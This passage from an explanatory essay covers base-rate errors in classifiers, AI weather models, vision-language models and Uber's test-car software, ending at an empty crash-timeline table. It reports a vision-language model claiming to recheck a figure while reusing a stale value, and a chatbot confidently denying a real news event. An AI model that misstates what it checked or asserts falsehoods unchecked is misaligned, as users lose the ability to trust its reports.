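A classifier that gives a cracked part a score of 0.5 percent may still be good at finding cracks. If most sound parts score 0.001 percent, the cracked part stands out, and a lower threshold would catch it. But if cracked and sound parts get the same range of scores, the classifier never learned what distinguishes them, so its d′ is zero and no threshold helps. Comparing the scores of known cracked parts with those of sound parts shows which problem the classifier has, as long as there are enough cracked parts.

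When the threshold is the problem and the base rate has changed, engineers can correct the scores without retraining the classifier. The same three researchers describe the problem in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002): a classifier's probabilities are not valid for real-world data if they rely on the frequencies of an unrepresentative training set. The correction replaces the old prior with the new one:

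corrected odds = odds from the score × (new prior odds / training prior odds)

Suppose the factory's classifier moves to a repair shop where 1 in 100 parts is cracked. The prior odds of a crack rise from 1:9,999 to 1:99, a factor of 101. A score of 0.5 percent means odds of about 1:199, and multiplying by 101 gives roughly 1:2, or a probability of about 34 percent. The part is still probably sound, but under the cost-weighted rule the shop should raise an alarm if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm.

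If the shop doesn't know its rate of cracks, it can guess one, correct all the scores, use their average as a better guess, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. This is less reliable for very rare hazards, because small errors in the scores of thousands of sound parts can outweigh the few cracked ones.

### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment, which Aditya Menon and colleagues proposed in 2020, applies the same idea to classifiers with many categories. A logit is the raw score a network gives each category before converting the scores into probabilities. The method subtracts the logarithm of each category's frequency in the training data from that category's logit. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) describes a use for it on a dataset with 6,472 images of the most common snake species and 5 of the rarest. At full strength,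 the adjustment multiplies the odds of the rarest species against the most common one by about 1,300. Engineers can make the adjustment after training or build it into the penalty used during training.

Logit adjustment aims to minimise the average of each category's error rate, so every species counts equally, however rare it is. This makes sense for identifying snakes, but an alarm needs more care. With two categories, logit adjustment amounts to assuming that half of all parts are cracked, which turns the factory's 0.5 percent into 98 percent. That figure isn't the probability of a crack in any real factory. Using it to decide when to raise an alarm treats a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone has made that judgement. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) describes an alternative, LADE, that uses the frequencies in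 the test data, so the categories need not be equally common.

Both corrections also assume that the network has learned exactly the frequencies in its training data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead averages the network's outputs over many images to estimate the prior it actually learned, and corrects for that. This improved accuracy in all twelve comparisons on two large image collections, but only by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

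### Counting the base rate twice

The base rate should enter the calculation only once. Suppose an engineer at the repair shop treats the 0.5 percent as pure evidence and multiplies its odds by the shop's prior odds of 1 to 99. The engineer would get a probability of about 1 in 20,000, when the correct one is about 1 in 3. The mistake is easy to make because the score seems to measure only how much the image resembles a crack.

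The same mistake can also make a classifier report rare categories too often. Training on equal numbers of cracked and sound parts already removes the effect of their real frequencies from the score, so logit adjustment based on the original frequencies would correct for them a second time. A part whose appearance was 1,000 times as common among sound parts as among cracked ones would then get a score of about 91 percent for a crack.

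*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* tested balanced sampling and logit adjustment, separately and together, on photographs in 100 categories. The most common category had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Balanced sampling alone gave 64 percent accuracy on common categories and 18 percent on rare ones, while logit adjustment alone gave 62 and 26 percent. Using both raised accuracy on rare categories to 31 percent but lowered it on common ones to 49 percent, and overall accuracy was lower than with either method alone.

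### When the hazards look different

A base-rate correction assumes that cracked parts and sound parts each look the same in the repair shop as in the factory. Suppose sound parts in the shop have more scratches, so that 10 percent of them show a faint line instead of 1 percent. The line is then only 5 times as likely on a cracked part as on a sound one, and the true probability of a crack is about 5 percent. The formula still gives 34 percent, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

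*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that logit adjustment assumes the examples within each category are distributed the same way in training and in use. It also notes that a few training examples are a poor guide to how varied a rare category will be in use, so the assumption is especially likely to fail for rare categories. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the assumption by dividing each category into subtypes and letting their proportions change. That would help if corroded cracks became more common and clean ones less common, but not if a kind of crack appeared that was absent from the training data.

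### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting is a good test of what happens when training data lacks a hazard, because researchers can remove the strongest storms and retrain the model. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. "Gray swans" are physically possible events that have never appeared in the record.

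The researchers started with data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and removed every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this excluded roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data but kept those storms. They trained five models on each version, then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

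The models trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The model trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. Yet this model was about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms, so ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem.

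A lower alarm threshold could make up for this only if the model still forecast lower pressures for storms that will reach Category 5 than for storms that stay at Category 3. That is doubtful, because the model forecast weakening. FourCastNet's training data also included equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics, but those storms develop differently, and including them did not help.

Two further versions tested whether the model would learn a prior about location. One was trained without strong storms from the western Pacific, and the other without strong storms from the North Atlantic. The model's inputs implicitly reveal location, so each version could have learned that strong storms never occur in the region where it had seen none. Both versions did much better there than the model trained without any strong storms, which shows that what the model learned about strong storms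 in one ocean partly transferred to another. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were as good as with the full data.

### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested existing models on a much larger set of events. They defined a record as any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for that place and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can account for many of the heat records. They compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

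Overall, most of the AI models forecast temperature better than the physics-based model HRES, and all of them forecast wind better. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, the interval between a forecast and the weather it predicts. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compared this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that no record is coming.

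But the error measure used in training could also explain why these models predict mild weather. Developers typically train them to minimise either squared error, which favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes, or absolute error, which favours the median. Suppose the record is 40°C, and there is a 70 percent chance of 38°C and a 30 percent chance of 42°C. The best single forecast is 39.2°C under squared error and 38°C under absolute error. Both are below the record, even if the model correctly estimated the chance of breaking it. If the temperature reaches 42°C, the forecast counts as a miss, and the error grows the further the temperature exceeds the record.

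*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined this explanation using forecasts for 2022. The lead author of the earlier study is also an author of this paper. The table gives the share of records each model missed and the share of its predicted records that occurred, at lead times of one to ten days.

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat forecasts that came true | Wind records missed | Wind forecasts that came true |
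|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 35% | 62% | 38% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 32% |
| Aurora | 73% | 71% | 90% | 64% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 24% |

For heat, the AI models missed more records but raised fewer false alarms, as they would with a stricter threshold. When Biegert and colleagues separated the information in the forecasts from calibration errors, they found that the models had roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration. Most of the gap therefore looks fixable by a correction after training. The wind results are less clear because GraphCast and Pangu-Weather did worse than HRES on both misses and false alarms, which a uniformly stricter threshold would not explain.

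Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold and HRES still did better than the AI models, which is evidence against this explanation. The two studies used different years, reference data and methods, so the disagreement remains unsettled for single-valued forecasts.

### Forecasting probabilities instead of single values

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of several dozen possible forecasts, rather than one middle value. If 15 of 50 forecasts exceed a record, the estimated chance of a new record is 30 percent. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two such models with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for heat in 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for Google's WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21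 percent for WeatherGen.

A statistical correction fitted to earlier years reduced the physics ensemble's rate of complete misses to between 9 and 16 percent, so most of them were also repairable. But the correction increased false alarms, and the corrected ensemble predicted records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred. The results also depended on the reference data. When forecasts were compared with weather station measurements, the AI models still did better, but about half of the records were above all of their forecasts.

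*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on temperatures far beyond previous records. In two-day heat forecasts, their advantage over the physics ensemble grew from 18–34 percent at the old record to 55–62 percent at two local standard deviations beyond it. However, only 28 observations were that extreme, and much of the advantage came from cases where no record occurred. At the old record, such cases accounted for about 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's improvement. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but WeatherNext 2 was slightly worse than the physics ensemble at predicting the records that did occur.

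AI has also become very good at predicting where hurricanes will go. In October 2026 Google DeepMind's model correctly forecast from the outset that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially pointed towards Louisiana, as Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. But a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not themselves rare. AI models can still struggle when the path is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon paths better than physics-based models overall, but predicted rare sudden turns worse.

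Intensity remains harder to forecast. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, studied 178 tropical cyclones. In 2025, WeatherNext 2's underlying model, FGN, gave better location forecasts than the physics ensemble for about 90 percent of the storms they could compare, but its peak winds were too weak. Its developers had trained it first on ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds, and then on more detailed data with stronger winds. The storms it forecast were still similar in strength to ERA5's, which suggests the earlier data still influenced its forecasts.

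These results make it likely that at least some AI models can forecast beyond a local record. They do not contradict Sun and colleagues, because a temperature that is unprecedented in London may be ordinary elsewhere in the training data. The later studies also left the strong examples in the training data. It is still unknown whether the newest ensembles could forecast a Category 5 storm after training only on weak ones.

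### Adding weight or adding examples

Engineers often try to prevent missed hazards by changing the training. They can reweight the data, multiplying the penalty for errors on each hazard example by a factor w. For the faint line on the engine part, the best score becomes 50w/(50w + 9,999). Setting w to 9,999 gives 98 percent, the same as logit adjustment. For a classifier that already distinguishes cracks well, reweighting therefore only changes the threshold, and it adds as many false alarms as lowering the threshold would. It can do more for a network that has learned little about the rare category, because the larger penalty pushes the network to learn the relevant features.

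Oversampling, which shows the network each rare example many times, has a similar effect on the score. For the rarest snake species to appear as often as the most common one, each of its 5 images would have to be shown about 1,300 times, and the network might memorise those images instead of learning what the species looks like. Neither method helps with a hazard that is absent from the data, since there are no examples to weight or repeat. Sun and colleagues make this point about gray swans.

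Realistic synthetic examples can fill gaps in training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to its starting conditions until a weather model produced a storm with a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They produced similar storms from four other hurricanes and suggest using them as training data.

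It is less certain that a generative AI model can produce storms stronger than those it learned from. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a rainfall generator, StormGen, trained without 96 extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. It still produced storms as long and intense as many of those withheld. But its instructions specified an extreme type of storm, so the test shows that it can generate an extreme storm on request. This is easier than recognising in advance that an ordinary-looking storm will become extreme.

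Synthetic hazards can cause false alarms in two ways. If weak storms turn violent too easily in the simulations, a forecasting model trained on them will predict too many violent storms. Even perfectly realistic examples make hazards more common in training than in the world, which raises every score. Engineers can correct the second problem by adjusting the scores to the real base rate after training. Suppose the factory trained its classifier on equal numbers of cracked and sound parts, using both real cracks and realistic synthetic ones. The faint line would score 98 percent, and correcting for a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would bring it back to 0.5 percent. The classifier would keep whatever it had learned about cracks from the extra examples.

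## Vision-language and language models that answer from expectation

A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in words, learns expectations about almost everything people write about, whereas an image classifier learns how common a few labelled categories are. Many developers build a vision-language model by connecting an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, to a language model already trained on much of the internet's text. In that text, chickens nearly always have two legs. If someone shows the model a chicken and asks how many legs it has, "two" is the most probable answer even without the image. That answer is correct for almost every photograph of a chicken, so testing the model on ordinary photographs cannot show whether it used the image.

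### Familiar objects with one detail changed

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) gave five leading models pictures of familiar things with a detail altered, such as animals with an extra leg, the three-stripe Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, and chessboards with an extra row. The models identified and counted everything correctly in the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17 percent, and it was 1 percent for birds with a third leg. About 76 percent of their answers on the altered pictures would have been correct for the ordinary object, and these answers made up roughly nine in ten of the errors.

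A model that relied on memory would also score perfectly on ordinary pictures, so the perfect score does not prove that the models can count legs. Two other results suggest that expectation contributed to the errors, along with poor counting. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, and writing the subject's name on the picture lowered it by 2 to 6 points, though neither changed the number of legs or stripes. The background result is weaker evidence, because a plain background may also make counting easier.

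An expectation can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. No such grid existed in any training data, yet the models often gave the number that the pattern predicted for the exceptional cell.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a small model on 197 pairs of pictures, each made up of an ordinary picture and a copy edited to change the correct count. The model counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures. For 131 of those 138, it gave the same number for the edited copy, where that number was wrong. *CDH-Bench* (2026) calls this failure "commonsense-driven hallucination", in which the model reports what is typically true even though the contrary evidence is visible, often conspicuously.

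### Newer models and rarer scenes

In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) asked each model every question twice, first without the image, to find out what it expected, and then with it. They did this because counting a model's errors on odd pictures assumes that every model expects the same answer, and they found that models agreed on the expected answer less than 80 percent of the time. Their 4,500 questions are about rare but possible scenes. In one, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the leading models answered 114.

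They then dropped the questions that a model had answered correctly without the image. On the remaining questions, the model's expectation was always wrong, so repeating it was an error. The last column of the table shows the share of repeated answers divided by the share of all wrong answers.

| Model | Repeated its no-image answer | Answered correctly | Share of errors that repeated the no-image answer |
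|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 70% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29% | 68% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 66% | 89% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% | 51% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 63% | 29% | 89% |

Each question had four options, so if errors had fallen evenly on the three wrong ones, only a third would have matched the no-image answer. Some of the other wrong options were probably less plausible, which would raise that figure, but hardly to 90 percent. The stronger models make fewer errors, and almost all of their remaining errors match the no-image answer.

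In all six families of open models that Ma and colleagues tested, the largest model repeated its no-image answer less often than the smallest, for example 30 percent against 52 percent in the InternVL3.5 family. These averages suggest that larger models are more likely to follow the image, although Ma and colleagues conclude that they are no better at resisting their expectations. The group of questions on which the image barely changed the model's confidence did not shrink reliably with model size, so some of a larger model's expectations remain about as fixed as a small model's.

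Most of these tests involve no danger. They show that an expectation can override visible evidence, but not how often a model would miss a cracked engine hub. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer, because its altered images include industrial objects and brain scans. To make the altered scans, the researchers replaced the tumour region in one type of MRI image with the same region from another type, so that the tumour no longer matched the surrounding tissue. Across all five kinds of image in the benchmark, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78 percent on originals to 47 percent on altered versions, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 71 to 47 percent. But noticing a mismatched scan is a different task from diagnosis, and the prompts mentioned what is normal before asking the question, which made the test harder than an ordinary inspection.

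### Models that follow the image against their knowledge

Other experiments found that models usually follow the image rather than their expectations. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, gave two models pictures of absurd scenes, each with an unfinished sentence. One picture showed a wolf howling at the sun, with the words "The wolf is howling at the". The researchers kept only the sentences that a model completed conventionally without a picture. With the picture, the two models still preferred the conventional word in 27 and 24 percent of cases. For the wolf, one model's probability for "moon" fell from 100 percent to 0.02 percent.

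*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. When asked what colour the strawberry in the picture was, all five were right at least 86 percent of the time. When asked what colour a strawberry *usually* is, they were right only 18 to 56 percent of the time, because they often named the colour in the picture.

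Models can also misread an altered image without falling back on an expectation. *Chartographer* (2026) changed the data in charts that models had already interpreted correctly. When a model then failed, it more often gave a new wrong answer than repeated its answer for the original chart. A new wrong answer suggests that the model noticed the change but misread it or reasoned badly, so weakening its expectations would not help much.

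These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests differ in how strong the visual evidence is. A strawberry's colour covers the whole object, while an extra leg is a small part that the model has to find and count. Ma and colleagues found that images overrode expectations most easily for physical properties and least easily for science and mathematics. The studies also tested different models, so the kind of visual detail probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But a system that combined a prior with evidence of varying strength would produce both patterns.

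### Models as biased Bayesian observers

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, turned that idea into a formula and tested it. They gave four small open models a question together with a passage and an image that supported different answers. The passage might describe a grey sky while the image showed a blue one. Their formula predicts which answer the model will favour:

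log-odds of the text's answer = prior log-odds + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

Each term except the weights can be measured separately. The prior is the model's preference between the two answers given only the question. The text evidence is how far the passage alone shifts that preference, and the image evidence is how far the image alone shifts it, counted as negative when it favours the image's answer. The two weights are the formula's only free parameters and are fitted for each model and dataset. If both equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule for two independent pieces of evidence. A weight above or below 1 means that source influences the model more or less when the two appear together than when it appears alone.

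The formula predicts that a model's preference changes gradually as one source gets worse. To test this, Barua and colleagues blurred the images and replaced random words in the passages. They fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then predicted the cases where both were. The formula explained between 80 and 86 percent of the variation in three models' preferences and 69 percent in the fourth's. A rule that always followed the more confident source did much worse, and so did Bayes' rule with both weights fixed at 1. When they instead blacked out parts of the image and made the passage less relevant, the original weights worked almost as well as newly fitted ones.

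Separating evidence from weights helps explain earlier reports that vision-language models have "blind faith in text". In Barua and colleagues' undamaged examples, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, because the answer is written in the passage, while the image has to be interpreted. Two of the models gave the image more weight than the text but could still follow the text. Suppose the text evidence is 3, the image evidence is −1.5, and the weights are 0.6 for text and 1 for the image. With a neutral prior, the total is 0.3, which slightly favours the text.

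A low weight on the image would matter most for rare hazards. Suppose an image is 1,000 times as probable with a hazard as without one. An image weight of 0.7 would reduce that likelihood ratio to about 126. With even prior odds, the model would still be confident that the hazard was there. With accurate prior odds of 1 to 500, the correct odds after seeing the image are 2 to 1 in favour of a hazard, but the model would arrive at about 1 to 4 and miss it.

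Barua and colleagues varied the evidence but did not separately vary the prior, so it is unknown whether the formula holds for rare hazards. The prior counted for about as much as Bayes' rule requires in three of the four models, but for only 53 to 66 percent of that in the fourth, Qwen3.5. Barua and colleagues suggest testing the formula on altered familiar objects, where a strong prior conflicts with what the image shows.

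### Where the visual evidence is lost

A model that miscounts legs may have missed the extra leg in the image, or may have registered it but not used it in the answer. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) examined models' internal states when their answers were wrong, and found that in most cases the states contained the visual evidence. An intervention that made the models' text processing draw more heavily on the part of the image with the object corrected 25 percent of these errors, compared with 12 percent of the errors for which the method had found no evidence in the internal states. The difference supports the distinction between missing and unused evidence, but three-quarters of the errors with evidence present remained.

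*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) similarly concludes that language priors suppress evidence the model has already perceived. Its evidence is that the chance of getting at least one correct answer rose by 15 to 22 percentage points when the model answered each question eight times instead of once. This is weak evidence, because eight guesses are more likely than one to include the right answer even if the model has perceived nothing.

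Lietzow and colleagues studied which attention heads, small components that carry information from one position in the input to another, determine a model's answer when an image conflicts with its stored knowledge. Disabling between 2.5 and 4.8 percent of the heads switched 68 to 96 percent of the knowledge-based answers to what the image showed, but switched at most 7.5 percent of the image-based answers. In these models, then, the image determines the answer by default, and a few heads in the later layers bring in stored knowledge. Ortu and colleagues also found a small group of influential heads in the final layers, and adjusting them could push answers towards the image or towards common sense.

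This is not yet a way to make models notice a third leg. Lietzow and colleagues analysed only pictures for which a model had correctly answered both the question about the picture and the one about the usual colour, so they excluded cases in which an expectation had wrongly overridden the image. Disabling the heads also makes the model worse at saying what is usual, which an inspector needs to know to recognise what is unusual.

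A model's own earlier words can also act as a prior. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) swapped the image after models had begun to reason about it. In one geometry problem, an angle changed from 60 to 50 degrees. The model wrote "Let me check the figure again" and then repeated the calculation with 60. As on the *Vincennes*, an earlier report replaced a fresh reading. A model's written statement that it has rechecked an image is therefore poor evidence that it did.

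### Examples, reasoning and corrections

Giving a model a few worked examples in the prompt can help it answer from what a picture shows. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, showed models up to 32 pictures with correct answers before each question. The tasks covered leg counts, colours, shapes, directions and spatial relations. With 16 examples, the largest model's accuracy rose by 27 points on altered pictures and by 3 points on ordinary ones. Because accuracy rose on both, the model had become better at telling them apart, not just more likely to report something odd. The examples also shifted the model's attention from the animal's name to its legs.

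Counting improved less consistently. In a model with 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 33 points on altered animals but fell by 7 on ordinary ones, so part of the gain seems to come from a change in the model's threshold for reporting an unusual count. The examples contained equal numbers of ordinary and altered pictures where possible, which may have made altered animals seem common. Psychologists used the same technique when they gave searchers a short run of trials in which targets appeared often. Smaller models gained less, and examples helped little when a model's basic visual ability was poor.

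More reasoning does not reliably fix the problem. Vo and colleagues found that as models reasoned at greater length, accuracy first rose, to about 40 percent on some of their questions, and then declined. When Ma and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step, it repeated the answer it had given without the image 48 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent without that instruction. Telling it to concentrate on the image reduced the rate only to 41 percent. Enlarged or cropped views of the important detail helped the two proprietary models in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, but had little effect or did harm in several open models.

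Engineers can also estimate the model's prior from the answers it gives without the image, then subtract it. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) reports that on one set of 460 questions, such a correction changed 59 answers, fixing 53 and spoiling 6. Accuracy rose by 22 points on atypical images and fell by 1.7 points on ordinary ones. The gain far outweighs the loss when the two kinds of image are equally common, but if only 1 image in 1,000 were atypical, the same correction would spoil about 77 answers for each one it fixed. It would then be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 77 times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be for a dangerous defect.

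Ma and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-VL-8B on short descriptions of real exceptions to its strongest expectations. The share of no-image answers that the model repeated when shown the image fell from 43 to 35 percent. Another training method reduced it further, to 32 percent, but also raised the number of questions the model answered correctly without an image from 147 to 385. Since the correct answers in this benchmark are the unusual ones, the method had apparently taught the model to expect the unusual, which would make its prior less accurate in ordinary use.

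### Base rates stated in words

Users sometimes tell a model how common something is. In Laubrock's authorship test, base models under-reacted to such statements and most assistants over-reacted. When the stated share of AI texts rose from 20 to 80 percent, the log-odds of "AI" should have risen by 2.77. The six base models shifted by only 6 to 51 percent of that amount. After post-training as assistants, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the correct amount, while the sixth, OLMo 3 Think, stayed at a little under half.

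Suppose the same multipliers applied to a rare hazard whose rate is given in the prompt as 1 in 1,000, and the evidence is 10,000 times as probable with the hazard as without it. The correct odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of the hazard. A model that exaggerated the prior log-odds by a factor of 1.3 would treat the rate as roughly 1 in 8,000, which leaves odds of only about 1.3 to 1. At a factor of 3.9, the effective rate would be below 1 in 100 billion, and no realistic evidence would be enough. A base model that gave the prior half its proper weight would treat the rate as about 1 in 33 and raise many false alarms.

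There are several reasons not to apply those factors directly. The study tested judgments of authorship, with stated rates no lower than 20 percent, so it shows a mechanism but provides no direct evidence about hazards. The size of the over-reaction also depended on wording. For one assistant, Gemma 3 4B, the shift fell from 10.7 to 5.6 when the prompt gave the share of human texts first. Post-trained models also gave more extreme log-odds in response to both the texts and the base rate. If a model exaggerates the evidence and the prior equally, it becomes overconfident without favouring either. The base rate still gained influence relative to how much the models' answers varied between texts in five of the six families. When Laubrock reversed the wording for three of them, the base rate gained influence in only one.

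The stated rate mostly moved the decision threshold, as signal detection theory predicts. Sensitivity (d′) changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. But many of the models could barely distinguish human text from AI text, and some ranked human texts as more AI-like than the AI ones.

### ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. When the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it hours later, it replied "That didn't happen" and denied both the invasion and the capture. *Wired* called such errors expected, because that version's training data ended in September 2024.

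*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) disputes that explanation. On 5 January, researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that the important difference was whether the system searched. Chatbots do not search for every question, because searching is slow and expensive. Automated routing determines when they search, and the companies do not disclose how it works.

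On CJR's account, ChatGPT had no news reports to weigh when it gave its first answer, so the answer probably did not result from giving them too little weight against a low prior. This resembles a person who stops searching before looking at the target. The evidence is indirect because nobody outside OpenAI has shown what the system did on 3 January. By 5 January there was far more coverage to find, and the company might have changed the routing.

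Even without a search, the confident denial was a mistake. Training data that end in September 2024 cannot show what happened in January 2026. The question itself was also evidence, since people are much more likely to ask about a president's capture after it has happened. Suppose the prior probability of such a capture was 1 in 1,000, and the question was 100 times as likely if it had happened. The probability would then have risen to about 1 in 11. "Probably not" would still have been a reasonable belief, but a 1 in 11 chance would have been ample reason to take a few seconds to check, as it would have been for Tyler at Opana.

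Expectations may also affect whether a system searches at all. Perplexity, another chatbot company, told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so might have devoted less computing to it. The company did not say what caused the flag. If the cause was the improbability of the event, the system was least likely to check improbable news, where checking matters most. Perplexity's answer also suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation, which could lead a user to distrust accurate reports.

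Similar failures could occur when someone asks a chatbot whether a symptom needs emergency care. The chatbot might give too little weight to a warning sign because the condition is rare, or it might never ask the question that would reveal the sign. Counting missed emergencies would not show which of these happened, or whether the chatbot simply didn't know about the condition. A useful test would compare emergencies that are equally severe and equally clear from the description but differ in how common they are. It would also include harmless cases, because otherwise a chatbot could get a perfect score by sending everyone to hospital. If the chatbot missed rarer emergencies more often, even when it had all the relevant symptoms and could identify the condition when asked about it directly, its prior would be the most likely cause.

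## Filters between detection and action in automated driving

A person can check a chatbot's answer about a rare event, but a driverless car acts on its own conclusions. Several stages of software between the car's sensors and brakes each discard some of the information they receive, because a car that braked hard for every plastic bag and stray reflection would endanger the traffic behind it. Any of these stages can also discard evidence of a real hazard that the sensors have detected, and a more sensitive sensor would not prevent this.

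### From sensor to brake

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives an unusually detailed public description of these stages. It covers a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing a prototype driving system. Newer systems divide up the work differently, but their designers still have to make assumptions about which hazards are likely.

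Uber's test cars, modified Volvo SUVs, carried cameras, radar and a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The lidar had a range of over 100 metres, about five seconds' driving at 45 mph. Sensor software has to separate real reflections from noise, and if it does this by discarding weak ones, it may discard the reflections from someone in dark clothing. Detection software then groups neighbouring reflections into objects, which works best for solid things that stand up from the road and less well for a sheet of floodwater.

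Many systems accept an object only after it has appeared in several successive frames, the snapshots that a sensor takes many times a second. This assumes that real objects persist and noise does not. Suppose that noise creates a false object in 1 percent of frames and the software requires three frames in a row. If errors are independent from frame to frame, the chance that a false object appears in all three frames of a given run is one in a million. At ten frames a second, a real object detected in 90 percent of frames is accepted after about 0.4 seconds on average. An object detected in half of frames takes 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 28 metres, and one detected in 30 percent takes about 5 seconds. Multi-frame confirmation therefore delays the response most for objects that are hard to detect, which are likely to include unfamiliar ones. It also gives little protection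 against a false object that lasts, such as a steady reflection.

The next filter is classification. Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and the label largely determined how it predicted the object would move. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path. It assigned pedestrians an expected destination only if they were near a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software could still predict a path for a pedestrian elsewhere from their observed speed, but only if it kept detecting them as a pedestrian. This requirement was a form of multi-frame confirmation, and people whose appearance or location was unusual were the least likely to meet it.

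The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, normally changed both gradually. Uber limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.7 g, and did not let the braking increase by more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at a constant 45 mph.

If avoiding a collision required exceeding its braking limits, the software held back its planned braking for one second, a step called action suppression. Uber introduced this step because the prototype sometimes detected emergencies that did not exist. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the human operator time to take over. After the delay, the software braked up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert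 and slowed the car gradually.

An emergency that already needed more braking than the limits allowed would usually need even more a second later. Under this rule, unless the obstacle moved or turned out to be false, the software would therefore not brake hard at all.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, outside any crosswalk. An Uber test car was approaching at about 44 mph, with the software driving and an operator behind the wheel. The table follows the NTSB's reconstruction from the car's data.

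| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
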